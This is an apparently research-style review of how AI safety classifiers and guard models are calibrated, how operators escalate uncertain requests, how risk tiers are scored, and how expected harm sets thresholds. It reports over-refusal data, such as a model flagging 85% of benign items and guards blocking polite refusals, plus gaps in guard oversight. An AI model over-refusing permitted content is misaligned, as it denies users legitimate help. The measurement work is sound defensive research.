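| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 12.7% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
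| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama flagged 85% of the benign items, including one in which someone described coming out to their parents. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. In effect, Llama fails closed and OLMo fails open on most difficult items, whatever default the operator sets in the router.

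Some of this behaviour comes from how the question is laid out. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false-alarm rate on the everyday-morality items rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. The same swap lowered Llama's false-alarm rate on the harmless questions that look dangerous from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instruction without moving the letters had a smaller effect, and the direction of error stayed the same in 11 of 12 tests. Anyone who uses a general model as a classifier should therefore test the exact prompt that will run in production.

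These are small models from around 2024, and larger companies use better classifiers, but newer models still have the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which Hu included for reference, had a false-alarm rate of 10% and missed 19% of the harmful items.

The dedicated guards had false alarm rates of 4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33% for the general models on the same items. They were also better calibrated on average. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were on content outside that policy. Its score doesn't indicate when a request falls outside the policy, so the router can receive a confident "safe" for a harm the guard doesn't cover. An operator who relies on such a guard needs to know its policy as well as its error rates.

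### What escalation removes

The last column of the table reports selective risk, the error rate on the cases that remain automated after the operator escalates those the classifier is least confident about. Coverage is the share of cases that remain automated. The area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (AURC) summarizes how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, and a lower value is better.

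Escalating the least confident half of cases helped every model, but by very different amounts. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell by two-thirds, with only about 16% of its errors in the half that stayed automated. For OLMo, that half contained about 38% of the errors, even though the two models had almost the same ECE. OLMo's confidence was about right on average, but it didn't separate mistakes from correct answers well. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

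Few services could afford to escalate half of their traffic. When Hu escalated only the fifth of cases where each model was least confident, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate still fell substantially, from 13.6% to 7.3%, but OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 29.0%. An operator can use a few hundred labelled cases to plot the error rate against the share of cases escalated before deciding whether to pay for reviewers.

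Here too, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at ranking cases by their risk of error. Its AURC, which measures this ranking, was worse for all six models, although its calibration error (ECE) was lower for all six. An operator choosing which cases to escalate should therefore use token probabilities where they are available.

A classifier can also escalate too much. *UniGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a small guard, one of which had extra training to improve its calibration. The version without that training scored well on the cases it decided itself, but these were a small, easy set, and it would have deferred most of the traffic. Selective risk is therefore hard to interpret without coverage.

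### The best model depends on the service

Hu combined the two kinds of error into a single cost:

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate.

Here π is the base rate and λ is how many times more a miss counts than a false alarm. When the two errors count equally, Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest R of the six general models if half the items are harmful, and OLMo has the lowest if no more than about 5% are. At a 5% base rate, OLMo's R is 0.12 and Qwen's is 0.18. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm at that base rate, Qwen's R is 0.22 and OLMo's is 0.36. Gemma has the lowest R only when harm is common and a miss counts much more than a false alarm.

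OLMo beats the other models at low base rates mainly because it flags so little, so its win is a weak reason to choose it. With a base rate of 5% and misses and false alarms weighted equally, a service with no classifier would have an R of 0.05, less than half of OLMo's. At a base rate of one in 1,000, none of the six would be better than no classifier unless a miss were about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio may well be higher than that for a request that could help someone build a weapon, but it probably isn't for a rude message.

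### Errors made with near-certainty

Escalation can't catch confident errors, so it makes sense to count them directly. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the share of test items that each guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, did well. Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these errors, although its largest version was the best at ranking harmful items above benign ones. LLaDA-Guard also had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for the largest Qwen3Guard.

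Unlike most guards, LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the hidden words' log-probabilities in the two cases. Every hidden word contributes to the score, so a single alarming phrase has less influence. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several ordinary guards a bit at a time, their scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared.

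Ordinary guards can also flag a harmless response because of the prompt that came before it. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 harmless responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the responses 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompts, and LLaDA-Guard 6 points more often. In a live system, an error like Qwen3Guard's would block a model's polite refusal of an unsafe request.

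LLaDA-Guard's calibration advantage doesn't hold on every dataset. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3. On a set of harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording, such as how to kill a mosquito, its ECE was 15.1%, again about twice Llama Guard 3's.

A guard model that reasons before it answers tends to give confident scores even in doubtful cases. Chegini and colleagues trained the same model to classify with and without written reasoning. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved overall accuracy. In one case, the model's estimate of the probability that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it wrote out its reasoning.

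In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found an extreme case, a guard for text and images with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. A default for uncertain requests would almost never apply to such a guard. Na's own guard, which answers without reasoning, has an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Sending the half of requests it was least confident about elsewhere cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

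*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) explains why a reasoning model gives its verdict a probability close to 100% whether it is right or wrong. By the time the model reaches its verdict, the text it has written already contains the conclusion, and the final token just copies it. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts doesn't help, because the model produces hardly any well-calibrated answers to reward. On OpenAI's moderation data, the largest model tested reached 88.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.7% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on labelled verdicts, without reasoning, gave almost the same accuracy (88.1%) and an ECE of only 3.9%.

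Reasoning guards are still an option. Chegini and colleagues kept most of the benefits of both modes by combining the two scores. But an operator who wants a usable uncertain band should take at least part of the score from a direct answer.

### When the operator sees only a verdict

Many commercial classifiers return only a decision. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained separate models to estimate whether a classifier's decision is correct, using only the request and the decision. The Microsoft team intended the method for services whose privacy rules stop staff from reading what users write. They tested it on 13 datasets with three open classifiers, which they treated as closed. Each time, they trained on 12 datasets and tested on the one left out.

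The guards were right between 58% and 69% of the time. The most accurate evaluators of their verdicts used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt. The best of these evaluators judged 84% of the verdicts correctly for the weakest guard, IBM's Granite Guardian. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who knows that a verdict is wrong also knows the right one, so an evaluator that is 84% accurate amounts to a second classifier with the same accuracy. An operator who can run GPT-5.4 on every request could use its answer directly.

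The cheaper evaluators, which also produce a probability, are more relevant to escalation. The best of them reduced the AURC from between 0.33 and 0.44 to between 0.17 and 0.22, so they put many of the guards' errors near the top of the queue. But if the operator wanted no more than 10% of the automated verdicts to be wrong, it could automate only 24% to 36% of verdicts, and the rest would need another check.

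The evaluators' probabilities were also unreliable on unfamiliar data, with an expected calibration error of about 21% at best. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the cut-off from measured error rates rather than taking the probabilities literally. But measuring error rates requires labelled cases, which a service with strict privacy rules lacks.

### Why calibration on balanced tests fails for rare harms

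Almost all of these results come from test sets with a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic. Calibration, like precision, depends on the base rate, so a probability that is right on such a test set is too high in a service where harm is rare.

The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) sets out. It is easiest to write in odds, where a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p):

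corrected odds = original odds × (odds of harm in the service / odds of harm in the test set).

On a test set that is half harmful, the odds of harm are 1. In a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, they are 1/999. A score of 90% on the test set corresponds to odds of 9. Multiplying by 1/999 gives corrected odds of 9/999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

| Calibrated score on a half-harmful test set | Corrected probability at a 1% base rate | Corrected probability at a 0.1% base rate |
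| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 91% |

A low base rate changes which requests are uncertain. A router that escalates scores between 40% and 60% looks sensible on the test set, but at a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would find at most about one harmful request in every 670. Requests that really have a 40% to 60% chance of being harmful score between 99.85% and 99.93%.

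The correction also magnifies small differences between extreme scores, which ECE hardly measures. Mistaking 99% for 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the ECE, but the correction turns those scores into 9% and 50%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which concerns medical classifiers, shows that the correction leaves an error in the log odds unchanged, so if a classifier's odds are ten times too high on the test set, they are still ten times too high afterwards. And if a guard gives nearly everything a score of 0 or 1, the correction leaves nearly all of its scores as they were.

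LLaDA-Guard needs the same adjustment, because the formula that turns its score into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If one text in 1,000 is unsafe, an operator would have to subtract about 6.9 from the score before converting it.

An average over a balanced set can also hide large differences between harmful and benign items. In Safety-Flag, Llama's ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones. In a service where nearly everything is benign, its overall ECE would approach 73%, about twice the figure on the balanced set. OLMo's would fall to around 6%, which would look excellent even though the model misses more than half of the harmful items. When harm is rare, harmful requests hardly affect the overall averages, so operators need to measure calibration and selective risk separately for those requests.

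### When the correction works

The formula assumes that only the proportion of harmful requests differs between the test set and the service, and that harmful and benign requests each look the same in both. Statisticians call this label shift. It doesn't change the ranking of requests, so *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) derives a useful check from it. If the classifier ranks harmful requests above benign ones less reliably in the service than in the test, something other than the base rate has changed. Attackers are an obvious cause, since they rewrite harmful requests to look benign.

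Studies outside AI safety suggest that the correction solves perhaps half of the problem. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) moved classifiers of emotion in text from one dataset to another. Correcting for the known base rates halved the extra error in their probabilities, from 0.112 to 0.055 on the Brier score (the average squared error of a probability). Estimating the new base rate from unlabelled text gave an extra error of 0.122, slightly worse than no correction. In *MASH-Bench* (2026), on classifying the risk of mass shootings, the classifier identified none of the highest-risk cases in a second data source, even after correction with the true base rate, because its inputs no longer contained the information it needed.

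An operator therefore has to know the base rate, which takes a lot of labelling to estimate when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 10,000 random requests to find ten harmful ones. Labelling only flagged requests takes less work, but it leaves out the harmful requests the classifier missed.

Fresh labels from the service are the most dependable way to repair a classifier's confidence, but they have limits. *Available Guardrails* (2026) simulated changes in traffic for classifiers that sort user queries. These classifiers automate only the decisions they can make with a guaranteed precision. When the simulation turned 5% of the confident, correct decisions into errors, new labels let the system automate about half its traffic at 91% precision. At 10%, no run could meet the guarantee, and the system would have had to escalate everything.

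A classifier can also lose its calibration when the underlying model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate on classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. After one model update, the rate rose to 15.12%, although the ranking of requests barely changed.

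## What changes when risk is sorted into ordered tiers?

With ordered tiers, confusing "low" with "medium" usually does less damage than confusing "low" with "high". But tiers help with uncertain requests only if the router receives an estimate of how likely each tier is. A single label leaves out most of that information, and the guards researchers have tested often pick the wrong tier.

### What a single label leaves out

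Suppose a classifier sorts requests by risk into tiers 1 (safe), 2 (low), 3 (medium) and 4 (high). The rest of this section uses the first row below as its example. Assume the probabilities already reflect how rare harm is in the service.

| Request | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Most likely tier | Mean tier | Chance of tier 3 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example | 46% | 28% | 16% | 10% | 1 | 1.9 | 26% |
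| Almost certainly safe | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1.1 | 2% |
| Clearly low risk | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Either harmless or very dangerous | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 1 | 1.9 | 30% |

If the router receives only the label "tier 1", it treats the example the same way as the request that is almost certainly safe. Of 1,000 requests like the example, about 260 belong in tier 3 or 4, and the router would allow all of them. The label is more likely to be wrong than right, because tiers 2 to 4 have a combined probability of 54%. Configuring the router to fail closed on uncertain requests doesn't help, because the label doesn't show that the classifier was uncertain.

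Sending the mean isn't much better. Three of the four requests have a mean of 1.9, but their chances of being in tier 3 or above range from 0% to 30%. Using the mean also assumes that the tiers are evenly spaced, when we know only that tier 4 is worse than tier 3, not by how much.

The relevant probability is the chance that an input belongs at or above the tier where the router's action changes. If the router restricts tier 3 and above, that probability is 26% in the example. Whether 26% justifies a restriction depends on how bad it is to wrongly restrict an input compared with wrongly allowing one. A classification error matters only if it crosses the boundary between tiers 2 and 3. Confusing tier 2 with tier 3 therefore changes the action, while confusing tier 1 with tier 2 does not, even though both errors are off by one tier.

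### A model for the boundaries

The usual statistical model for ordered categories works on these boundary probabilities directly. Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, write it as

log [P(tier ≥ k) / P(tier < k)] = α_k + β·x.

Here x stands for the features of the request and β for their weights. Each boundary k has its own constant α_k, but all boundaries share one β. Statisticians call this the proportional-odds model because a change in the features multiplies the odds at every boundary by the same factor.

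Suppose the user in the example adds a sentence that doubles the odds of reaching each tier above 1. The chance of tier 2 or above rises from 54% to 70%, of tier 3 or above from 26% to 41%, and of tier 4 from 10% to 18%. Tier 1 now has a 30% probability and tier 2 has 29%. The most likely tier is still 1, so a router that receives only the label would get the same input as before.

The shared β is convenient but may be wrong for safety tiers. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) rates harmful responses from level 1 to level 4. For privacy invasion, general discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2 and detailed instructions are level 3. Level 4 covers instructions that someone could act on and that extend the harm from individuals to groups. The number of potential victims therefore matters a lot at the boundary between levels 3 and 4, and probably little between levels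 1 and 2.

In simulations, Edlinger and colleagues found that proportional-odds models often gave poor risk estimates when the proportional-odds assumption was false, even with a lot of data. They generally recommend multinomial regression, which ignores the order and gives each category its own weights. It needs more data because it has more parameters to estimate, for example 33 instead of 13 with ten features and four tiers. Another option keeps the boundaries between tiers but gives each boundary its own weights. This can produce impossible probabilities, such as a higher chance of tier 3 or above than of tier 2 or above.

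An operator can check any model's calibration one boundary at a time by treating "tier k or above" as a yes-or-no outcome. An operator who checked only the lowest boundary, between safe and everything else, would learn little about calibration at the highest one, where a mistake is likely to matter most and labelled examples are scarcest.

### Scoring a forecast by distance

Plain accuracy counts every wrong tier as equally wrong. The ranked probability score, which Edward Epstein introduced in 1969, takes distance into account. For K tiers it is

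RPS = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ (F(k) − I(k))², summed over k from 1 to K − 1.

F(k) is the predicted probability that the request belongs in tier k or lower, and I(k) is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of the squared differences between F(k) and I(k) across the boundaries between tiers. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 when all the predicted probability is on the tier at one end of the scale and the request belongs in the tier at the other end.

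In the example, F is 0.46, 0.74 and 0.90 at the three boundaries.

| True tier | Calculation | RPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.54² + 0.26² + 0.10²) / 3 | 0.12 |
| 2 | (0.46² + 0.26² + 0.10²) / 3 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (0.46² + 0.74² + 0.10²) / 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | (0.46² + 0.74² + 0.90²) / 3 | 0.52 |

Swapping the probabilities of tiers 1 and 3 produces a second forecast, with 46% on tier 3. If the request belongs in tier 4, both forecasts give it a 10% chance, and a score that ignores order would be the same for both. The RPS falls from 0.52 to 0.34 because the second forecast puts more of its probability near tier 4.

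The score is also "proper", meaning that a classifier gets the best expected result by reporting the true probabilities. Its main weakness for this purpose is that it penalizes a confident forecast equally whether it is two tiers too low or two tiers too high, which few safety operators would want.

### Naming a range of tiers

A classifier can also return a set of plausible tiers instead of one. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, build such sets with conformal prediction, which works as follows:

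1. Collect labelled requests that the classifier has not trained on, and compute the RPS of each one's true tier.
2. Choose a cut-off that about 90% of those scores fall at or below (slightly more, to allow for the limited sample).
3. For a new request, compute the RPS for each possible tier and keep every tier at or below the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.30, the set in the example would be tiers 1 to 3. With a cut-off of 0.20, it would be tiers 1 and 2. The router can act automatically when the whole set is on one side of its boundary and escalate the request when the set crosses it. For example, if the router restricts tier 3 and above, a set of tiers 1 to 3 crosses the boundary.

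The sets always cover a run of adjacent tiers. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of crash injuries, gives the practical reason that such a set can't leave out a middle category while keeping both ends. Haas and colleagues use the example of doctors who disagree about a melanoma patient, with one group expecting survival of under a year and another expecting well over five years. Listing only those two outcomes would understate the uncertainty.

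How the set grows also affects how far it misses by. In an example from Haas and colleagues, five ordered categories have probabilities of 9%, 12%, 40%, 4% and 35%. A method that starts from the most likely category and keeps adding the more likely neighbour produces a set of categories 1 to 3, which leaves out category 5 despite its 35% probability. Their RPS method grows the set outwards from the median and produces categories 3 to 5. On average, the true category is 0.74 steps outside the first set and 0.30 steps outside the second. In their tests on medical images, photos of faces and tabular data, the RPS sets were not always the smallest, but they tended to miss by less.

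The 90% guarantee is only an average, and it assumes that new requests resemble the labelled ones. As with calibration, rare harm barely affects the average. If 99.9% of requests belong in tier 1, a classifier that always returns "tier 1" meets the guarantee. To avoid this, an operator would have to set the cut-off separately for each true tier, which requires labelled examples of the most dangerous requests.

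Coverage can be uneven even when serious cases are fairly common. *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz, 2022) builds prediction sets for a model that grades narrowing of the spinal canal as none, mild, moderate or severe. The sets contained the true grade 90% of the time overall. Coverage was about 99% at the top of the lower spine, where narrowing was rare, but 83% at the level with the highest average severity. It was also lower for mild and moderate cases than for those graded none or severe, although the sets for mild and moderate cases were larger.

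Large sets were still useful for finding cases that needed a closer look. A radiologist found significant anomalies, such as metal implants, blurring from movement or a tumour, in 17 of the 70 patients with the largest average sets, compared with five in a random sample of 70. This supports escalating requests with large sets, at least when unusual inputs are accidental. An attacker may be able to write a harmful request that gets a small set of low-risk tiers.

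### Microsoft's levels and Qwen's middle tier

Microsoft's Azure filter rates text as safe, low, medium or high severity, separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers choose the severity level at which filtering starts, and they can set different levels for prompts and completions.

| Setting | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strictest | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
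| Middle | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Most permissive without approval | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

Only Microsoft-approved customers can turn the filter off or have it label text without blocking. No setting blocks text rated "safe". The service can return the level for each category and whether it filtered the text, but the documented responses contain no probabilities for the levels, so developers have little information for telling a doubtful "low" from a clear one. According to an October 2024 version of Microsoft's documentation, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered and the response includes an error message. Unless the developer's code checks for that error, the unrated text is treated as if it were "safe".

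These levels rank how severe the content is, not how a service should respond to the writer. In the self-harm category, one example of "low" is a person asking for advice because they have had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide. The strictest setting blocks that message. "Medium" includes both people describing their own wish to hurt themselves and bullies telling others to do it, so a filter that blocks "medium" content stops both. Edlinger and colleagues warn against merging medical categories that need different treatment, and the same objection applies here. An operator needs to know the type of content as well as its level to respond well.

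Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is a middle tier that the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the F1 scores on prompts of a mid-sized guard trained with this label and one trained with only "safe" and "unsafe".

| Test set | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
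| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

On the first three sets, the better reading of the middle tier scored 5 to 10 points above the two-label guard, and the worse reading scored 2 to 11 points below it. On Aegis 2.0, neither reading beat the two-label guard. The Qwen team's reported averages for its guards use the better reading on each test set, so an operator can expect those results only if it has enough labelled traffic to tell which reading suits its policy.

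The choice between strict and loose mode can also affect languages very differently. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the largest guard scored 92.1 in English in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode. Its score fell from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic, and from 83.9 to 43.9 on average across 30 less common languages. The guard apparently put far more of the harmful prompts into the middle tier in those languages than in English. An operator who tested loose mode only in English could end up with a service that is much more permissive for users of other languages.

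### How often guards get the tier right

BingoGuard's test set contains 988 model-written responses, which experts rated for severity. The table shows the share of responses at each severity level that each of several guards flagged as unsafe.

| Guard | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
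| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Many policies would allow level 1 content, so the low figures there do not necessarily reflect mistakes. Errors at level 4, the most severe level, are harder to excuse. Llama Guard 3 missed a quarter of the responses at that level, a slightly larger share than at level 3.

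Naming the exact risk level is harder than flagging harmful content. BingoGuard, which Yin and colleagues trained for the task, had an average F1 of 78.4 across the levels, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt. Human annotators also found it difficult. Even with credit for near misses, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of BingoGuard's apparent errors may therefore be cases on which careful people would disagree.

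An ordinary guard's probability of "unsafe" is a poor basis for tiers because, as Yin and colleagues found, it is only weakly related to severity. Llama Guard 3's average probability was above 90% at every severity level, from mild to extreme. Among 279 prompts with several responses each, ranking the responses by probability gave the wrong severity order for 56 prompts with Llama Guard 3 and for 80 with BingoGuard itself. A high probability means the guard is confident that something breaks the policy, and it can be as confident about a mild insult as about a bomb recipe.

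In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the operator moves the cutoff between safe and unsafe content. They sorted 4,000 prompts and responses into benign, low, moderate, high and extreme risk, then scored guards at three cutoffs, adjusting each open guard's threshold for each one. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0 at the strictest cutoff to 67.1 at the loosest, and BingoGuard's fell from 81.8 to 68.3.

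Part of that drop comes from the mix of test items, because F1 falls when harm is rarer, and half the items count as harmful under the strictest cut but only a quarter under the loosest. If a guard had 85% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate under both cuts, its F1 would drop from 85 to 74 for that reason alone. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.67 under the strictest cut, the same score a guard would get by flagging everything, so its adjusted threshold may have been useless there.

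Ding and colleagues' own guard, FlexGuard, fell less, from 84.0 to 78.3. It gives each item a severity score from 0 to 100, and the operator picks a threshold, which is easy to move. But the score has the same limitation as the mean tier, because a request that is certainly moderate and one that is either benign or extreme could both score 50.

### Close to the right tier

Researchers often report how many predictions fall within one tier of the correct answer, which can make a model look better than it is. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested models on posts about suicide, sorted into four tiers: indicators of risk, thoughts of suicide, suicidal behaviour and attempts. Between 82% and 91% of predictions were correct or one tier off. The best prompted model on this measure, a version of Gemini with cautious instructions, correctly identified only 94 of the 212 posts about attempts. With only four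 tiers, a model that labelled every post "behaviour" would be within one tier on all posts except those in the lowest.

OpenAI's moderation service tended to rate risk too high instead in one of the configurations tested, putting 69 of 123 posts about behaviour and 21 of 54 posts about suicidal thoughts into the "attempt" level. Reviewers who rely on it would probably miss fewer emergencies, but they would see so many false ones that they might stop taking the top level seriously.

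Agreement between models can also be misleading. *Rating the Raters* (2026) had language models rate text on scales such as insult and violence. The models agreed closely on violence, but the steps of that scale were out of order, which usually means that some middle rating is not the most likely one at any severity. Merging neighbouring levels can repair such a scale, so an operator whose middle tier has this problem may be better off with fewer tiers.

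The top tier can also be difficult to identify when it depends on how actions combine. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents that use tools. Three leading models, acting as judges, matched the correct grade more than 85% of the time and were off by less than 0.4 of a level on average. All three were weak at the top level, where one harmful action escalates an earlier one. They noticed the worst single step, such as sending data outside the organization, but missed the escalation. The study therefore keeps a programmed check for such chains.

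### Five million emergency visits

Hospital emergency departments have sorted patients into ordered tiers for decades, and their records show what happened to those patients afterward. Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, in which nurses assign each patient a level from I (most urgent) to V (least urgent). A cautious system tolerates more overestimates of urgency than underestimates, because overestimating mainly uses up beds and staff, while underestimating can delay treatment a patient urgently needs.

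*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. It compared the level assigned to each patient with the care they later received. Nurses over-triaged 28.9% of visits and under-triaged 3.3%.

That ratio makes the system look more protective than it was. Few patients are critically ill, so there are far more opportunities to over-triage than to under-triage. Recall was not high despite the many false alarms. Only 65.9% of patients who needed a critical intervention had been placed in level I or II, and the rest included patients with strokes and septic shock.

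The order of the levels made some of the errors less serious. Nurses under-triaged 60.9% of the patients who needed the most urgent life-saving care, but about three-quarters of the under-triaged patients were in level II, one step down and still in the high-acuity group.

Nurses put 61.4% of all visits in level III, so the system had little ability to distinguish among patients in the middle. Better information might have helped more than different cutoffs between levels. Many under-triaged patients in level III later received concentrated glucose, and the records of many of those patients already showed that they were taking diabetes drugs. Sax and colleagues suggest flagging such histories at triage.

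Over-triage also harms patients, because crowding makes others wait longer. Moving the cutoff to make the default stricter or looser would only have traded one error for the other, and it can't fix a tool that makes both errors more often for one group. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients and a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage.

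Sax and colleagues judged each decision by what happened later, which nurses couldn't fully know. Even nurses with perfect probabilities would "mistriage" some patients by that standard, just as 54% of requests like the four-tier example would fall outside their most likely tier. The results also apply to version 4 of the index, which version 5 replaced in 2023.

### Rounding up a whole model

AI companies use tiers for models as well as for requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) said the company would treat this coding model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model to be treated this way. "High" means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but couldn't rule it out.

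The decision rested on three tests: professional hacking competitions, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary for "High" but not sufficient, because the competitions involve isolated skills, the second test covers only web applications, and the simulated networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Although OpenAI was still uncertain whether the model belonged in "High", it chose that tier and turned on the matching safeguards.

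OpenAI also counts missing answers towards the higher tier in its biology tests. When a model refuses to answer a question, the company treats the refusal as a success in deciding whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, because the model may know the answer. Azure treats a missing severity level the opposite way.

This is a fail-closed rule, but OpenAI applies it only after a model has passed tests that could have excluded the higher tier, and it still placed GPT-5.3-Codex below "High" for AI self-improvement. Without that condition, restricting whatever can't be ruled out would be unworkable for individual requests. The request in the four-tier example has a 10% chance of being in tier 4, and even the request that is almost certainly safe has a 1% chance, so the router would have to treat both as high risk.

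## Which action minimises expected harm when the risk is uncertain?

If an operator knows how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, the best action is the one with the lowest expected harm, calculated by multiplying each outcome's harm by its probability and adding the results. For an uncertain request, the best action is often to run a second check or use a weaker model rather than to fail open or fail closed. But operators often lack good estimates of the probability or severity of the rarest and worst harms. Several other rules are meant to work without these estimates, but each has a serious weakness.

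### The two-action rule

Start with a router that can only allow or block, and let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 10, the probability threshold for blocking is 10/110, or about 9%. Only the ratio matters, so harms of 10 and 1 would give the same threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. A bank, for example, may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

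At a base rate of one in 1,000, a request flagged by the earlier example classifier has an 8.7% chance of being harmful, just under the threshold. Allowing it causes 8.7 units of harm on average and blocking it causes 9.1, so the operator would do slightly better to ignore the flag. During a crash that no attacker caused, allowing a request causes 0.1 units of harm on average and blocking it causes about 10, so failing open does less harm unless a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

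The harm from a wrong decision can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment above 15% and a $1,000 payment above 4%. An AI company has the same reason to set a lower threshold for refusing questions about pathogens than for refusing requests for rude poems.

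*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) states that this threshold is optimal only if the classifier is calibrated. An operator with unreliable scores can instead try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost, a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes.

### When a second look is worth its cost

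Now add a third action, review, which costs r for any request, and suppose that the reviewer is always right. Review is cheaper than allowing when r is less than p × C_miss, and cheaper than blocking when r is less than (1 − p) × C_false alarm. It is therefore the best action when

r / C_miss < p < 1 − r / C_false alarm.

If a review counts as 2 units of harm and the errors are weighted as before, review minimises expected harm for requests with a 2% to 80% chance of being harmful. Without review, the router would allow those below about 9% and block the rest. For the flagged request with an 8.7% chance of being harmful, review reduces the expected harm from about 9 units to 2. Review stops being worthwhile for any request once it counts as more than about 9.1 units, because that is the highest expected harm an uncertain request can have under the two-action rule.

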